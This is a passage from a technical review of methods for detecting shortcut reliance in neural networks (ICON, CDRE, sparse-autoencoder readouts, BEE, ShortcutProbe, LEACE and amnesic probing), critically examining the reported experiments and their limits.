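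They compared ICON with seven other methods, including linear probes. The error is the share of total importance that a method assigns to the wrong variables, so 0 is perfect and 1 is completely wrong. The last column gives the true importance of the 13 concepts that affect the image but not the label.

| Layer | Error, ICON | Error, best other method | True share of the 13 concepts unrelated to the label |
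|---|---|---|---|
| Two before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 (marginal R²) | 72–84% |
| One before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 (partial R²) | 32–46% |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 (partial R²) | 1–2% |

ICON was much more accurate in the two inner layers and needed less data. Its error stopped improving at about 250 images, whereas partial R² needed about 5,000 to match it one layer before the output. When the correlation between an irrelevant concept and a real one rose from 0 to 0.6, the irrelevant concept's importance as measured by linear probes grew 8 to 12 times, compared with an increase of at most a fifth for ICON.

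But the "true importance" in this experiment is the share of a layer's variance that a concept causes, which is not the same as how much the model relies on that concept. Two layers before the output, most of that variance came from concepts that barely affected the output. The inner layers therefore test whether ICON measures encoding correctly, and the output layer tests whether it measures reliance. At the output layer, partial R², a much older and simpler method, did slightly better than ICON. The comparison with probes is also somewhat unfair, as the researchers acknowledge, because a probe's score isn't meant to be a share of variance.

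The next experiment used photographs of skin lesions. The researchers added a microscope artifact to between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a network on each of the ten resulting datasets. The network depended more on the artifact when it appeared more often in training. Removing it from the test images lowered balanced accuracy by 0.2 percentage points when the training rate was 10% and by 7.0 points when it was 90%. ICON's measure of the microscope's importance in the output rose from about 0% to 43% of the total for all the supplied concepts and classes.

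The researchers took the network trained on images without the microscope artifact and audited it on nine image sets, in which the correlation between melanoma and the microscope ranged from 0.30 to 0.94. The linear probe's score for the microscope rose with the correlation, reaching 12% of the total. An equal split among the nine artifacts and nine diagnostic classes would give each 5.6%, so the probe scored the microscope well above average even though the network had not been trained on it. With ICON, the microscope's share stayed below 1% in the last two layers on all nine sets.

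The same thing happened when two artifacts were correlated. The researchers took the network trained with the microscope in 40% of melanoma images and audited it for a timestamp, which was missing from all the training data. ICON's score again stayed below 1%, while the probe's score rose with the correlation between the timestamp and the microscope. They also tried two measures of how much the output changes when the activations move in a concept's direction. One gave the timestamp about 9%, and the other varied between 0.5% and 11% on similar audit sets.

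The researchers assumed that an artifact absent from training has no importance in the last two layers. This is reasonable but not certain, because a network may react to an unfamiliar object. They tested whether ICON can detect a learned shortcut, but only on an audit set where the microscope's correlation with melanoma was 0.30. The test therefore doesn't show how often ICON would miss a learned shortcut at a correlation of 0.9, where the calculation above suggests a problem.

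### Sex and binge drinking

Rane and colleagues also audited a network that predicts from a brain scan whether a middle-aged or older person regularly binge drinks. Its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 50% for chance, so it might have detected a weak sign of heavy drinking in the brain. The audit covered 30 concepts, including sex, income, body mass index and scanner settings.

ICON attributed about 40% of the variance in the output to sex, more than to any other concept. Whether the person actually binge drank explained almost no variance beyond what sex explained. The linear probes also ranked sex highly, but gave substantial scores to binge drinking itself, body mass index and a history of addiction. It would be hard to tell from the probes alone whether the network had found a real sign of drinking.

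To check the result, the researchers retrained the network on a sample in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated. Its accuracy fell to 53.3%, so about two thirds of the margin over chance disappeared. The original network was also no more accurate than guessing from sex alone, which would have been right about 61% of the time because sex and binge drinking had a correlation of about 0.23 in the original sample.

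Retraining produces a different network, so it doesn't prove what the original one used, but it does show that most of the accuracy disappears without the correlation. A second type of network reached 61.2% on the original sample, and ICON attributed about 46% of that network's output to sex, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the data.

For a network that predicts age from brain scans, ICON attributed about 77% of the output's variance to age and less than 1% to a few other concepts, leaving about 22% that no concept on the list explained. The probes also ranked employment status and sex highly. ICON's rule needs an independent check here, because if the network had used signs of retirement as a clue to age, ICON would have attributed the variance they share to age.

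The researchers therefore built test sets in which a concept was no longer correlated with age. They could do this for six of the eight concepts they wanted to check, and none of the six had a significant effect on the network's error. A statistical test of whether the predictions depended on each concept, given age and the other seven, found small dependencies for the three concepts that ICON had ranked highest after age. Neither check found evidence that the network relied on the three concepts that only the probes had ranked highly, although the first check could not include employment status because the youngest groups contained no retired people.

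### What ICON cannot detect

Like a linear probe, ICON detects only linear relationships between concepts and activations. It may therefore underestimate the importance of a shortcut that the network encodes nonlinearly and count the rest of its importance as unexplained.

The method also cannot find a shortcut that is missing from the list. A large unexplained share may mean that a concept is missing, but it does not identify which one. The share is also hard to interpret because it combines missing concepts with nonlinear encoding. In the skin-lesion networks, it was about 80% or more in every hidden layer. In the output, it was about 55% for the network that never saw the microscope and 42% for the network trained with the microscope in 40% of melanoma images.

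ICON assigns variance shared by several concepts to the strongest one. This is a convention, because the data cannot determine how to divide that variance. Rane and colleagues recommend treating a high score as a reason to run a targeted test, such as one on data without the correlation.

### CDRE: the angle between two probes

Another way to use probes is to compare their directions. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, fitted two linear probes at every layer of a language model, one for the task label and one for the shortcut. The measure, called CDRE, is the absolute cosine of the angle between their weights:

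CDRE = |w_task · w_shortcut| / (‖w_task‖ ‖w_shortcut‖)

It is 0 when the two directions are perpendicular and 1 when they lie along the same line. The idea is that a shortcut does harm when the network represents it in the same direction as the label.

Singh fine-tuned two small language models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, on three tasks. In two of them, the models classified the sentiment of film reviews, and the planted shortcut was either capitalisation or a speaker prefix. The third was natural language inference, where the number of words shared by the two sentences was a natural shortcut. Singh varied how often the shortcut agreed with the label, up to 99% of training examples.

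Capitalisation reduced accuracy the most. As its rate rose from 0% to 99%, accuracy on reviews without the shortcut fell from 93.2% to 49.0% for Llama, which is no better than guessing, and from 91.8% to 60.2% for Gemma.

The next table comes from a separate comparison at a rate of 99%, with more training data. The gap is accuracy on examples where the shortcut works minus accuracy on examples without it. The last column shows the results after Singh added a penalty on CDRE to the training objective.

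| Shortcut | Model | Gap (points) | Accuracy without the shortcut | The same, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalisation | Llama | 30.2 | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capitalisation | Gemma | 37.4 | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 14.0 | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 11.5 | 88.2% | 88.0% |
| Shared words | Llama | 15.0 | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Shared words | Gemma | 13.0 | 81.3% | 91.3% |

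Capitalisation had the highest CDRE in the deeper layers, at about 0.26 to 0.28 for Llama and 0.31 to 0.34 for Gemma. It also had the largest gaps. Singh concludes that CDRE tracks how much damage a shortcut does. However, the plots show CDRE only for models trained at the 99% rate, so they do not show that it rises as a shortcut becomes more common.

The speaker prefix is a problem for CDRE. Probes could decode the prefix almost perfectly, but its direction was nearly perpendicular to the label's. The paper reports final CDRE values below 0.01 for both models, although its plots of the deeper layers show values between about 0.08 and 0.15. Singh treats the prefix as easy to decode but doing little harm, even though its gaps were almost as large as those for shared words, and Llama's gap was about 30 points with less training data. Someone relying on a low CDRE would have wrongly concluded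 that the model was safe, but would have been right to expect that a penalty on CDRE would not help.

The two activations from the beginning of this section are an example. When y and s are uncorrelated, the best probe for y has the direction (1, 1) and the best probe for s has the direction (1, −1), so CDRE is 0. But if the network's output were h₁ alone, it would equal y + s and depend on both equally. CDRE cannot detect this because it is calculated without the weights that the network itself uses.

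CDRE can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the network. If the shortcut and the label agreed on every example used to fit the probes, the two probes would be identical and CDRE would be 1 for any network. The gains from the penalty also need replication, because they are exactly 10.0 percentage points in all four rows where the penalty helped, which would be an unlikely coincidence.

Two other papers give further reasons for caution about a probe's direction. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to break down the activations of a language model answering "True" or "False". Of the 100 latents most closely aligned with a truth probe, only 12 were among the 100 that most affected the model's answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found that the direction also depends on how the researcher fits the probe. Probes fitted without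 a penalty on the weights decoded their target, but their directions failed when the researchers tested them by intervention.

### What a correlational audit needs

An audit that only observes activations should start with a balanced audit set, in which the suspected shortcut is unrelated to the label. The 1,000 bird photographs from the first section contain only 25 in each of the two conflicting groups. Taking 25 from every group gives a balanced set of 100. The researcher can also keep all 1,000 and count each conflicting photograph 19 times. This uses more of the data, but an average accuracy over the four groups would only be about as precise as one from 190 separate photographs. Glocker and colleagues similarly balanced their X-ray test sets by drawing patients repeatedly to even out differences in race, age and disease. If the researcher also uses the repeated examples to fit a probe,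 all copies of an example must go into either the training data or the test data.

Balancing soon becomes impossible as the list of concepts grows. Ten yes-or-no concepts have 1,024 combinations, and some may not exist, such as young retired people in the brain-scan data. Because some correlations remain, it makes sense to measure all the rival concepts together, including the label. Joint measurement does not replace balancing, though. In the microscope example, balancing the audit set raised ICON's score for a real shortcut from 3% to 31%.

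The audit also needs a comparison with a model known not to use the shortcut, ideally one with the same design and training but without the shortcut in its data. This comparison shows how decodable the feature is when learning it would not have helped the model. In the skin-lesion experiment, the early layers encoded the microscope whether or not the network had seen it in training. The microscope kept a large share through to the output only in the network trained with it.

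A perfect comparison model is rarely available for real data. For X-rays, Glocker and colleagues used for comparison a network with random weights, one trained on everyday photographs, and disease detectors trained only on White patients or only on men. Sutariya and Petersen report that the diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as the network trained on everyday photographs. They take this as a sign that these diagnostic networks had learned a racial shortcut only slightly, if at all.

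Two networks can have the same hidden layers and differ only in the weights of the output layer. Every probe on the hidden layers will then give the same result for both, even if one network relies on race and the other ignores it. A comparison of two models should therefore also include their outputs on the balanced set. If the outputs differ, changing the feature in the input or erasing it from the activations can test whether the difference is due to reliance on that feature.

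## Can a linear readout reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed?

A linear readout can reveal shortcuts that nobody has listed if another model supplies a large pool of candidates. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) supplies thousands of unnamed latents. BEE takes its candidates from image captions or texts and compares them with a classifier's weights. ShortcutProbe needs no candidates. It looks for directions in the activations that account for a classifier's mistakes, but it doesn't name them. With all three methods, someone still has to judge whether a finding is irrelevant to the task.

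### Searching with a sparse autoencoder

The audits in earlier sections began with a list, such as seven surface features of a post or 30 concepts for a brain scan. An SAE replaces the list with its latents. The search has five steps:

1. Run the labelled examples through the model, and use the SAE to turn each example's activations into a list of latents.
2. Calculate each latent's average value in each of the two classes, and keep the k latents whose averages differ most.
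3. Fit a logistic regression to those k latents, with a penalty on the absolute sizes of the weights so that many of them become zero.
4. Take the latents with the largest weights, read the texts on which they are most active, and describe what those texts have in common.
5. Decide which descriptions have nothing to do with the task.

Let zⱼᵢ be the value of latent i on example j, and let n₁ and n₀ be the numbers of training examples in the two classes. The difference in step 2 is

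dᵢ = | (1/n₁) Σ zⱼᵢ (class 1) − (1/n₀) Σ zⱼᵢ (class 0) |

This difference depends on both how strongly and how often a latent activates. The next table shows three hypothetical latents for telling machine-written texts from human-written ones.

| Latent | Value when active | Active in machine texts | Active in human texts | dᵢ | AUC on its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final full stop | 5 | 80% | 20% | 3.0 | 0.80 |
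| Rare symbol | 50 | 4% | 0% | 2.0 | 0.52 |
| Formal tone | 2 | 90% | 40% | 1.0 | 0.75 |

With k = 2, the search would keep the rare symbol and discard the formal tone, although the tone is a far better predictor. A larger k reduces this risk but leaves more latents to read. Step 2 also discards any latent with the same average in both classes, so it would miss a rule such as "a hashtag or a link but not both".

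The researcher needs labelled examples and an SAE trained on the layer being probed, but no list of concepts. The latents this method finds are only candidate shortcuts, because among 100,000 latents, some will differ between the classes by chance (a later section covers how to control for this), and others may respond to the dataset that a text came from. The readout also predicts the labels rather than the model's output, so testing whether the model relies on a latent requires a further step, such as setting the latent to zero.

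### An early example from Anthropic

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), by Bricken, Marcus and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, reports a shortcut found this way. The researchers asked readers to treat the note like preliminary results that a colleague shares at a lab meeting. They trained classifiers on synthetic data to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to biological weapons.

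One latent with a large weight towards "harmless" responded to instructions about academic formatting, which say little about whether a request is dangerous. In three synthetic datasets, it was active in 10–15% of examples, most of them harmless. When the researchers removed the latent and refitted the classifier, performance fell on some of the synthetic datasets but stayed about the same on a dataset labelled "human". The cue seems to have come from how the synthetic prompts were made, so testing on another synthetic dataset with the same pattern would not have exposed it.

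The researchers chose text to activate this latent, and that text misled both the SAE classifier and one fitted to the raw activations. Because this test changed the input, it is better evidence of reliance than the weight alone. It also shows that an SAE can help find a shortcut in a classifier that does not use the SAE.

Bricken and colleagues considered latents particularly well suited to finding spurious correlations in labelled text. In their comparison, the individual activations with the largest weights led to much less effective test cases. But single activations are a weak baseline, and a fairer comparison would use the whole probe.

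### SAE readouts against ordinary probes

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, made that comparison on 113 two-class datasets. The tasks included recognising front-page headlines, spam and ungrammatical sentences. Most experiments used Gemma-2-9B, an open language model, and published SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 or 1 million latents. The researchers took the activations at the last token of each text and fitted readouts to 16 or 128 latents.

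They asked whether SAE readouts would help someone who already had five ordinary methods, including logistic regression and small neural networks. For each dataset, they chose the method with the best validation AUC and recorded its test AUC, first without the SAE readouts and then with them. With plenty of balanced training data, an SAE readout had the best validation AUC on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the SAE readouts slightly lowered the average test AUC. Adding them also brought no meaningful gain when training examples were scarce or one class was much more common. When some labels were deliberately wrong, an SAE readout did worse on average than logistic regression.

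A readout on latents might still do better when the data change if the latents correspond to real concepts. Kantamneni and colleagues tested this on eight tasks with altered test sets. Three used texts in another language, three changed the names of historical figures or replaced them with cartoon characters, and two used harder versions of standard language tests. The SAE readouts often did worse than logistic regression.

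One task was to detect the phrase "living room" in English sentences. A single latent had an AUC of 0.99 on ordinary test data but only 0.64 after the researchers translated the sentences into French. It activated strongly on the English phrase but not at all on the French one. Its description, "mentions of living rooms or parlors", gave no reason to expect this. A latent can therefore look relevant to the task and still fail under new conditions.

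Bricken and colleagues, by contrast, had found that an SAE classifier beat one using raw activations on their task, with an AUC of 0.96 against 0.90 on prompts in other languages and encodings. They had trained the SAE on extra biology text and used each latent's highest value anywhere in the prompt, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues mostly used the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the highest value over all tokens, SAE readouts beat the ordinary probe on 19.6% of a sample of datasets, up from 2.2%. The share fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes could also use every token. Those percentages match 9, 1 and 4 datasets out of 46, although their paper describes a sample of 60.

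### Full stops, numbers and text length

SAEs may still help find shortcuts even if they perform poorly as classifiers. Kantamneni and colleagues also looked for the single most predictive latent in each dataset. The table shows some that they considered potentially spurious.

| Task | What the latent seems to respond to | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Human or GPT-3.5 text | Full stops and other punctuation | 0.82 |
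| Headlines from the Obama years | Strings of numbers | 0.78 |
| Three tasks on news topics | Length of the text | 0.99 |
| Questions about causes | Questions that begin with "Why" | 0.95 |

The punctuation latent led them to a fault in the first dataset. The AI texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. A cue that is either present or absent has an AUC of 0.5 plus half the difference between its rates in the two classes, so it would reach 0.82 only if those rates differed by 64 percentage points. The probes used activations from the last token, which made a difference in the final character especially easy to detect.

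An ordinary probe pointed to the same cue. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to the activations for this task and ran it over 2.8 million tokens from a large collection of other text. Most of the tokens with the highest average scores were punctuation, such as a full stop followed by a closing quotation mark. But the researchers had already found the cue with the SAE, so they knew what to look for. The surface-feature audits in the second section could also have found it, but only if someone had put the final character on the list.

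Kantamneni and colleagues see two remaining advantages for SAEs. First, public websites already describe many latents. Second, an ordinary probe has a single direction, which gives only the most relevant broad feature, while an SAE readout can separate several features of different importance. The second advantage would matter for a dataset where punctuation, length and tone all predict the label.

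The search can also find wrong labels. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent was active on many clearly ungrammatical sentences that were labelled grammatical. A majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a random sample of 1,000. An ordinary probe also revealed the wrong labels, but the latent was more accurate on the mislabelled sentences.

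### Judging which latents are irrelevant

Automatic descriptions of latents can be wrong. The punctuation latent's description was "statistical or numerical data and measurements". Another latent identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who relied on these descriptions would have misunderstood the first shortcut and wrongly suspected the second latent. It is safer, though slower, to read the texts that activate a latent and check the suspected cue in the data.

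Even a correct description of a latent may not show whether it is a shortcut. "Why" is a normal way to ask about a cause, so the latent for such questions may be legitimate evidence. The latent for text length also had an AUC of 1.000 on a fourth task, and the paper classifies that result as spurious too. Judging by the dataset's name, the task was to identify short texts, in which case length was the intended feature.

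Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether a language model could make these judgements. For three of the tasks with altered test data, they took the eight latents that differed most between the classes. One language model described the latents, and another, OpenAI's o1, ranked the descriptions by relevance. They then fitted readouts to the top-ranked latents, varying the number from one to eight. If the low-ranked latents were shortcuts, dropping them should have improved performance on the altered data.

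Going from eight latents to one raised the AUC by 0.024 on the living-room task and by 0.052 on a task about whether a sentence answers a question. For the third task, recognising politicians among historical figures, the paper's main text reports that the AUC "increases" by 0.077, but cites this as evidence that the task needs all eight latents. The appendix states that dropping latents failed on this task, so "increases" is probably a mistake for "decreases".

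Even the two gains were small compared with the loss from altering the data. The researchers concluded that shortcuts were not the main reason for the poor results, and that the latents themselves did not generalize to the new conditions.

The ranking was also a poor guide to which latents would generalize. For the living-room task, o1 ranked a latent about laboratory equipment last, but it had the highest AUC of the eight on the French sentences (0.648). The rank correlation between relevance and AUC on those sentences was only 0.17 across all eight latents, but 0.75 without the laboratory latent. The researchers did not investigate why the laboratory latent did so well. Its description may have been wrong, or the test set may have contained its own shortcut.

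Some shortcuts may not appear among the latents. An SAE does not rebuild the activations perfectly, and Bricken and colleagues found that a classifier fitted only to the part it failed to rebuild did about as well as one fitted to the latents. They did not investigate further, but suggested that this remainder contains traces of every latent, because training with a penalty makes the latents smaller than they should be. Whatever the reason, reading the latents cannot show what information in the remainder predicts the label.

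### BEE: comparing class weights with words

BEE, the method in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, 2024; ICLR 2026), starts with words instead of unnamed latents. It uses models that place inputs and words in the same space, such as CLIP, which OpenAI trained to give a picture and its matching caption similar lists of numbers, called embeddings. A linear readout on CLIP's embeddings has one list of weights per class, and each list is the same length as a word's embedding, so the researchers can measure how similar a class's weights are to the embedding of any word or phrase.

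The method starts each class's weights at the embedding of its name, such as "fire truck", then trains the readout on the labelled images. To find candidate shortcuts, it runs a captioning model over the images and extracts key phrases from the captions. A language model and a dictionary of word relations then remove phrases that refer to the classes themselves. The remaining phrases name concepts that should not determine the label, such as "bamboo forest" for a bird classifier. The method produced 294 candidates for Waterbirds and 368,170 for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

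Let s(k,c) be the similarity between the weights of class k and the embedding of concept c. An introduction to BEE by bit-ml, the group behind the method, scores a concept by comparing its similarity to one class with its highest similarity to any other:

spur(k,c) = s(k,c) − max over j ≠ k of s(j,c)

The formula in the ICLR paper subtracts the lowest similarity to any class instead. This can change the ranking when there are more than two classes, as in the invented example below.

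| Class | Similarity to "firefighter" | Minus highest other | Minus lowest | Similarity to "street" | Minus highest other | Minus lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire truck | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.32 |
| Ambulance | 0.10 | −0.20 | 0.08 | 0.31 | −0.03 | 0.29 |
| Peafowl | 0.02 | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.02 | −0.32 | 0.00 |

For fire trucks, bit-ml's formula ranks "firefighter" well above "street" (0.20 against 0.03), while the paper's formula ranks "street" first (0.32 against 0.28). Streets may be a real shortcut for telling vehicles from birds, but bit-ml's formula gives "street" a low score because it subtracts the highest similarity among the other classes, and two classes share the concept. The paper's formula subtracts the lowest similarity, which keeps "street" but can also flag a concept for many classes at once when a single class is very unlike it.

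The last step is to choose a cut-off. BEE sorts a class's scores from high to low, smooths the resulting curve and draws a straight line between its ends. It keeps the concepts up to the point where the curve lies farthest below the line.

BEE's main advantage is that it needs no conflicting examples. If every waterbird in the data is on water, no photograph will produce an error that reveals the shortcut. But training may still leave some weight on the background, as the penalty did in the first section's bird example.

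However, a high score doesn't prove that training created the association. CLIP may already place "firefighter" close to "fire truck", and the weights start from the class name. If the similarities in the table were the same before training, the score would still be 0.20. Comparing scores before and after training would help separate what the readout learned from what CLIP already contained. Păduraru and colleagues acknowledge that separating the two remains an open problem.

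### Testing BEE's concepts

Păduraru and colleagues used an image generator to test three of the ImageNet concepts. For each concept, they made 1,000 pictures of an animal alone and 1,000 of the same animal with the concept, and checked them by hand. None of the pictures contained the suspected class, such as a fire truck.

| Animal and added concept | Correct, animal alone | Correct, concept added | Suspected class predicted |
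|---|---|---|---|
| Peafowl, firefighters | 100.0% | 5.3% | 93.4% (fire truck) |
| Mexican hairless dog, man reading a newspaper | 47.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% (crossword) |
| Bernese mountain dog, shrimp and pasta | 99.8% | 10.6% | 37.2% (American lobster) |

The firefighter result is strong evidence, because nearly all the misclassified pictures were labeled as the class that BEE had predicted. In the other two cases, more than half of all the pictures were labeled as something other than the animal or the suspected class. Adding any prominent object might lower accuracy, and testing a third set of pictures with an unrelated object would have shown by how much.

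The researchers then tried the pictures on networks trained on ImageNet without CLIP. The table shows the original classifier and five of these networks.

| Model | Peafowl alone | With firefighters | Bernese mountain dog alone | With shrimp and pasta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP with readout | 100.0% | 5.3% | 99.8% | 10.6% |
| AlexNet | 100.0% | 4.6% | 96.2% | 23.3% |
| ResNet-50, first version | 100.0% | 30.1% | 73.9% | 54.5% |
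| ResNet-50, second version | 100.0% | 80.1% | 99.7% | 88.4% |
| ViT-L/16 | 100.0% | 55.9% | 95.3% | 76.0% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 100.0% | 98.3% | 99.2% | 88.1% |

The drops in networks that never used CLIP suggest that the association between firefighters and fire trucks comes at least partly from ImageNet. But the drops ranged from less than one percentage point to about 95. The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in their trained weights, yet one lost 70 points and the other 20. A concept that BEE finds in one classifier is therefore worth testing in another, but finding it in the first does not show how much the second relies on it. For these networks, the paper reports only how often they recognised the animal, not how often they predicted a fire truck or a lobster.

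The paper's abstract describes concepts that cut ImageNet accuracy by up to 95%, but this figure is for one class, measured on pictures generated to contain the concept.

Păduraru and colleagues tested the claim about missing counterexamples more directly. They removed all the conflicting groups from the Waterbirds training data and trained a readout with a penalty that pushes the classes toward equal similarity to each concept BEE had found. Worst-group accuracy rose from 43.2% to 57.9%. The same penalty with randomly chosen candidates gave 46.6%, so most of the gain came from choosing the right concepts. Worst-group accuracy also rose from 18.6% to 31.3% on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled as offensive or not, but hardly changed on the celebrity photographs (9.6% to 10.4%).

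The concepts BEE found were more mixed. For Waterbirds, it found "forest" and "bamboo" for landbirds and "lake" and "boat" for waterbirds, as expected. For offensive comments, it listed "hate" and "troll", which may be legitimate evidence. In radiologists' notes on chest X-rays, "chest examination" counted towards "no finding". Adding that phrase to every note raised the share of "no finding" notes that the classifier recognised by 2.1% and lowered the share for notes with a finding by 2.2%, so the classifier did use this shortcut, but only weakly.

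BEE can miss anything that the captions omit or the filter removes. A captioning model might describe a chest X-ray without mentioning the small metal token that identified the hospital in the first section's example. The researchers point out that CLIP's embeddings may lose low-level details such as patterns in a few pixels, and a readout on those embeddings could not learn or reveal them. BEE can also report shortcuts that the readout doesn't use. If the embeddings of "duck" and "lake" are similar, a readout that detects only ducks will also have weights similar to the embedding of "lake".

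### ShortcutProbe: one prediction across different classes

A classifier's mistakes might reveal a shortcut that nobody has listed. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) looks for features shared by examples of different classes that receive the same prediction. If a classifier labels both a duck on a lake and a sparrow on a lake "waterbird", something the two pictures share may explain both predictions.

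The method starts with a probe set, which consists of labelled examples that the classifier did not train on. It freezes the network and searches for a small number of directions, K, in the activations of the last hidden layer. If the columns of the matrix A are these directions and v is an example's activations, the part of v that lies along them is

Pv = A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv

The search adjusts A to minimise

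average loss of the final layer on Pv, for the predicted class + η · average of ‖Pv − v‖²

The first term rewards directions that are enough to reproduce the prediction, whether or not it was correct. The second term, weighted by η, keeps Pv close to the original activations.

For example, suppose the last hidden layer has two activations, one for the bird and one for the background. Each is +1 for water and −1 for land. The final layer computes bird + 2 × background and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. A duck on a lake has activations (1, 1) and a score of 3. A sparrow on a lake has activations (−1, 1) and a score of 1, so the classifier wrongly calls it a waterbird. With only the background term, both images score 2 and the predictions stay the same, but with only the bird term, the sparrow scores −1 and its prediction flips. The background is therefore a candidate shortcut.

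The definition does not exclude the intended feature, though. The classifier's own weight direction, (1, 2), includes the bird and reproduces both scores exactly. The search selects the background only if the probe set contains enough mistakes. With equal numbers of ducks and sparrows, the average logistic loss is 0.13 for the background and 0.18 for the classifier's own direction. If 95% of the pictures are ducks, the loss for the background is unchanged, but the loss for the classifier's own direction falls to 0.06.

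This makes the choice of probe set crucial. Zheng and colleagues sort the examples in each class by loss and use the higher-loss half as a stand-in for the mistakes. If a classifier is right 90% of the time in every class, four fifths of that half are correct predictions. The researchers then keep the examples with the most confident predictions, which may change the proportion. The method brought little improvement when they built the probe set from the Waterbirds training images, because the network already classified most of those images correctly.

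After finding the directions, Zheng and colleagues retrain the final layer so that it can no longer predict the label well from them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 80.3% to 90.8% on Waterbirds and from 45.6% to 83.4% on the celebrity photographs. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays grouped by race and gender, it rose from 22.0% to 75.0%.

These gains do not show that the directions represent shortcuts. On Waterbirds, retraining the final layer on the same held-out images without looking for shortcuts gave 90.3%. On CheXpert, the method still helped with random directions in place of the learned ones. The researchers also found that six directions worked best on CheXpert, and noted that the dataset has six spurious attributes. But those attributes are combinations of three racial categories and two genders, which a network could encode with as few as three directions, so the match may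 be a coincidence.

ShortcutProbe requires no vocabulary, so in principle it can find a shortcut that no caption would mention. But it does not label the shortcut, so someone would have to look at the examples that lie farthest along each direction and work out what they share. The method can also miss a shortcut that causes no errors in the probe set. If every waterbird in that set is on water and every landbird is on land, a classifier that detects only the background makes no mistakes, and ShortcutProbe has little information to separate the background from the bird.

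## What do erasing a feature and retraining the last layer show?

Erasing a feature from a network's activations tests whether the output depends on that feature. But if the feature is correlated with the label in the data used to fit the erasure, the output can change even when the network ignores the feature. Retraining only the last layer on balanced data tests whether the activations contain the intended feature but the original last layer gave more weight to the shortcut.

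### Erasing a feature by projection

Let w be a probe's weights, scaled to length 1. The simplest way to erase the probe's feature is to subtract the part of the activations h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

For example, if w = (0.6, 0.8) and h = (1, 1), then w·h is 1.4 and h′ is (0.16, −0.12). Since w·h′ is always 0, the old probe now gives every example the same score.

After a probe's direction is projected out, a new probe may still predict the feature, because other directions can also carry information about it. Suppose a shortcut s is +1 or −1 equally often, and two activations each equal s plus independent, normally distributed noise, with a standard deviation of 1 in the first and 2 in the second. The best linear probe gives the first activation four times as much weight as the second and predicts s with 87% accuracy. After that probe's direction is projected out, a new probe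 still reaches about 65%.

*Null It Out* (2020) therefore repeats the procedure. Its method, iterative nullspace projection, fits a probe, projects out the probe's direction and fits another probe to what remains, until no probe does better than always choosing the most common class. The example has only two activations and each projection removes one dimension, so nothing remains after the second.

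Projecting out the difference between the two classes' average activations does less damage. In the example, this difference points along (1, 1), and removing it leaves h₁ − h₂, which has the same average for both values of s. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) compared one such projection with 35 rounds of the iterative method for removing gender from word representations. The single projection made gender about as hard for linear classifiers to predict and changed the similarities between other words less.

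*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit of this kind. It rests on a theorem: no linear predictor can beat a constant one exactly when every class has the same average activations. Part of the proof is short. For a convex loss such as the logistic loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at the class's average score. If all classes have the same average activations, they also have the same average score, so a constant predictor does at least as well. For a feature with two values, the edit is

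h′ = h − d · [a·(h − m)] / (a·d), with a = Σ⁻¹d

where m is the average of all the activations, d is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. The direction a is the one that a squared-error probe without a penalty would find. LEACE thus measures the feature with the best probe but subtracts along d. In the example, this changes the activations by an average squared distance of 3.6, compared with 4.5 for the projection along (1, 1).

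*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that, despite this guarantee, a linear score can still have a high AUC when the class averages are equal. Suppose a score is always 0 for negative examples, and for positive examples it is 1 with probability 0.75 and −3 with probability 0.25. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression gives the score no weight, but its AUC is 0.75. Later layers of a network are nonlinear and could use such a pattern. *LEACE* also proposes erasing the feature at every layer in turn.

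### Testing reliance with amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used erasure to test whether BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context, relies on a given property. They erased the property from the activations just before BERT's word-prediction layer, passed the edited activations to the rest of the network and measured how much its predictions changed.

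Any edit may damage the model, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table shows the results when the input included the word BERT had to predict. BERT's accuracy before any edit was about 94%.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy, random directions | Word accuracy, property erased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation, such as subject | 76.0% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
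| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Type of name, such as person | 93.5% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

A probe could decode the start and end of phrases with accuracy well above the majority-class rates of about 59%, yet erasing this information did no harm. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the damage from erasure. Ravichander and colleagues likewise found that networks encode properties they do not need.

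Elazar and colleagues conclude that the other four properties matter for predicting words. The evidence is strong for the 12 parts of speech, where erasing the property loses 32.2 points and removing random directions loses only 4.5. The evidence is weak for grammatical relations, because erasing them removes 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations for each token, and removing random directions causes 94% as much loss.

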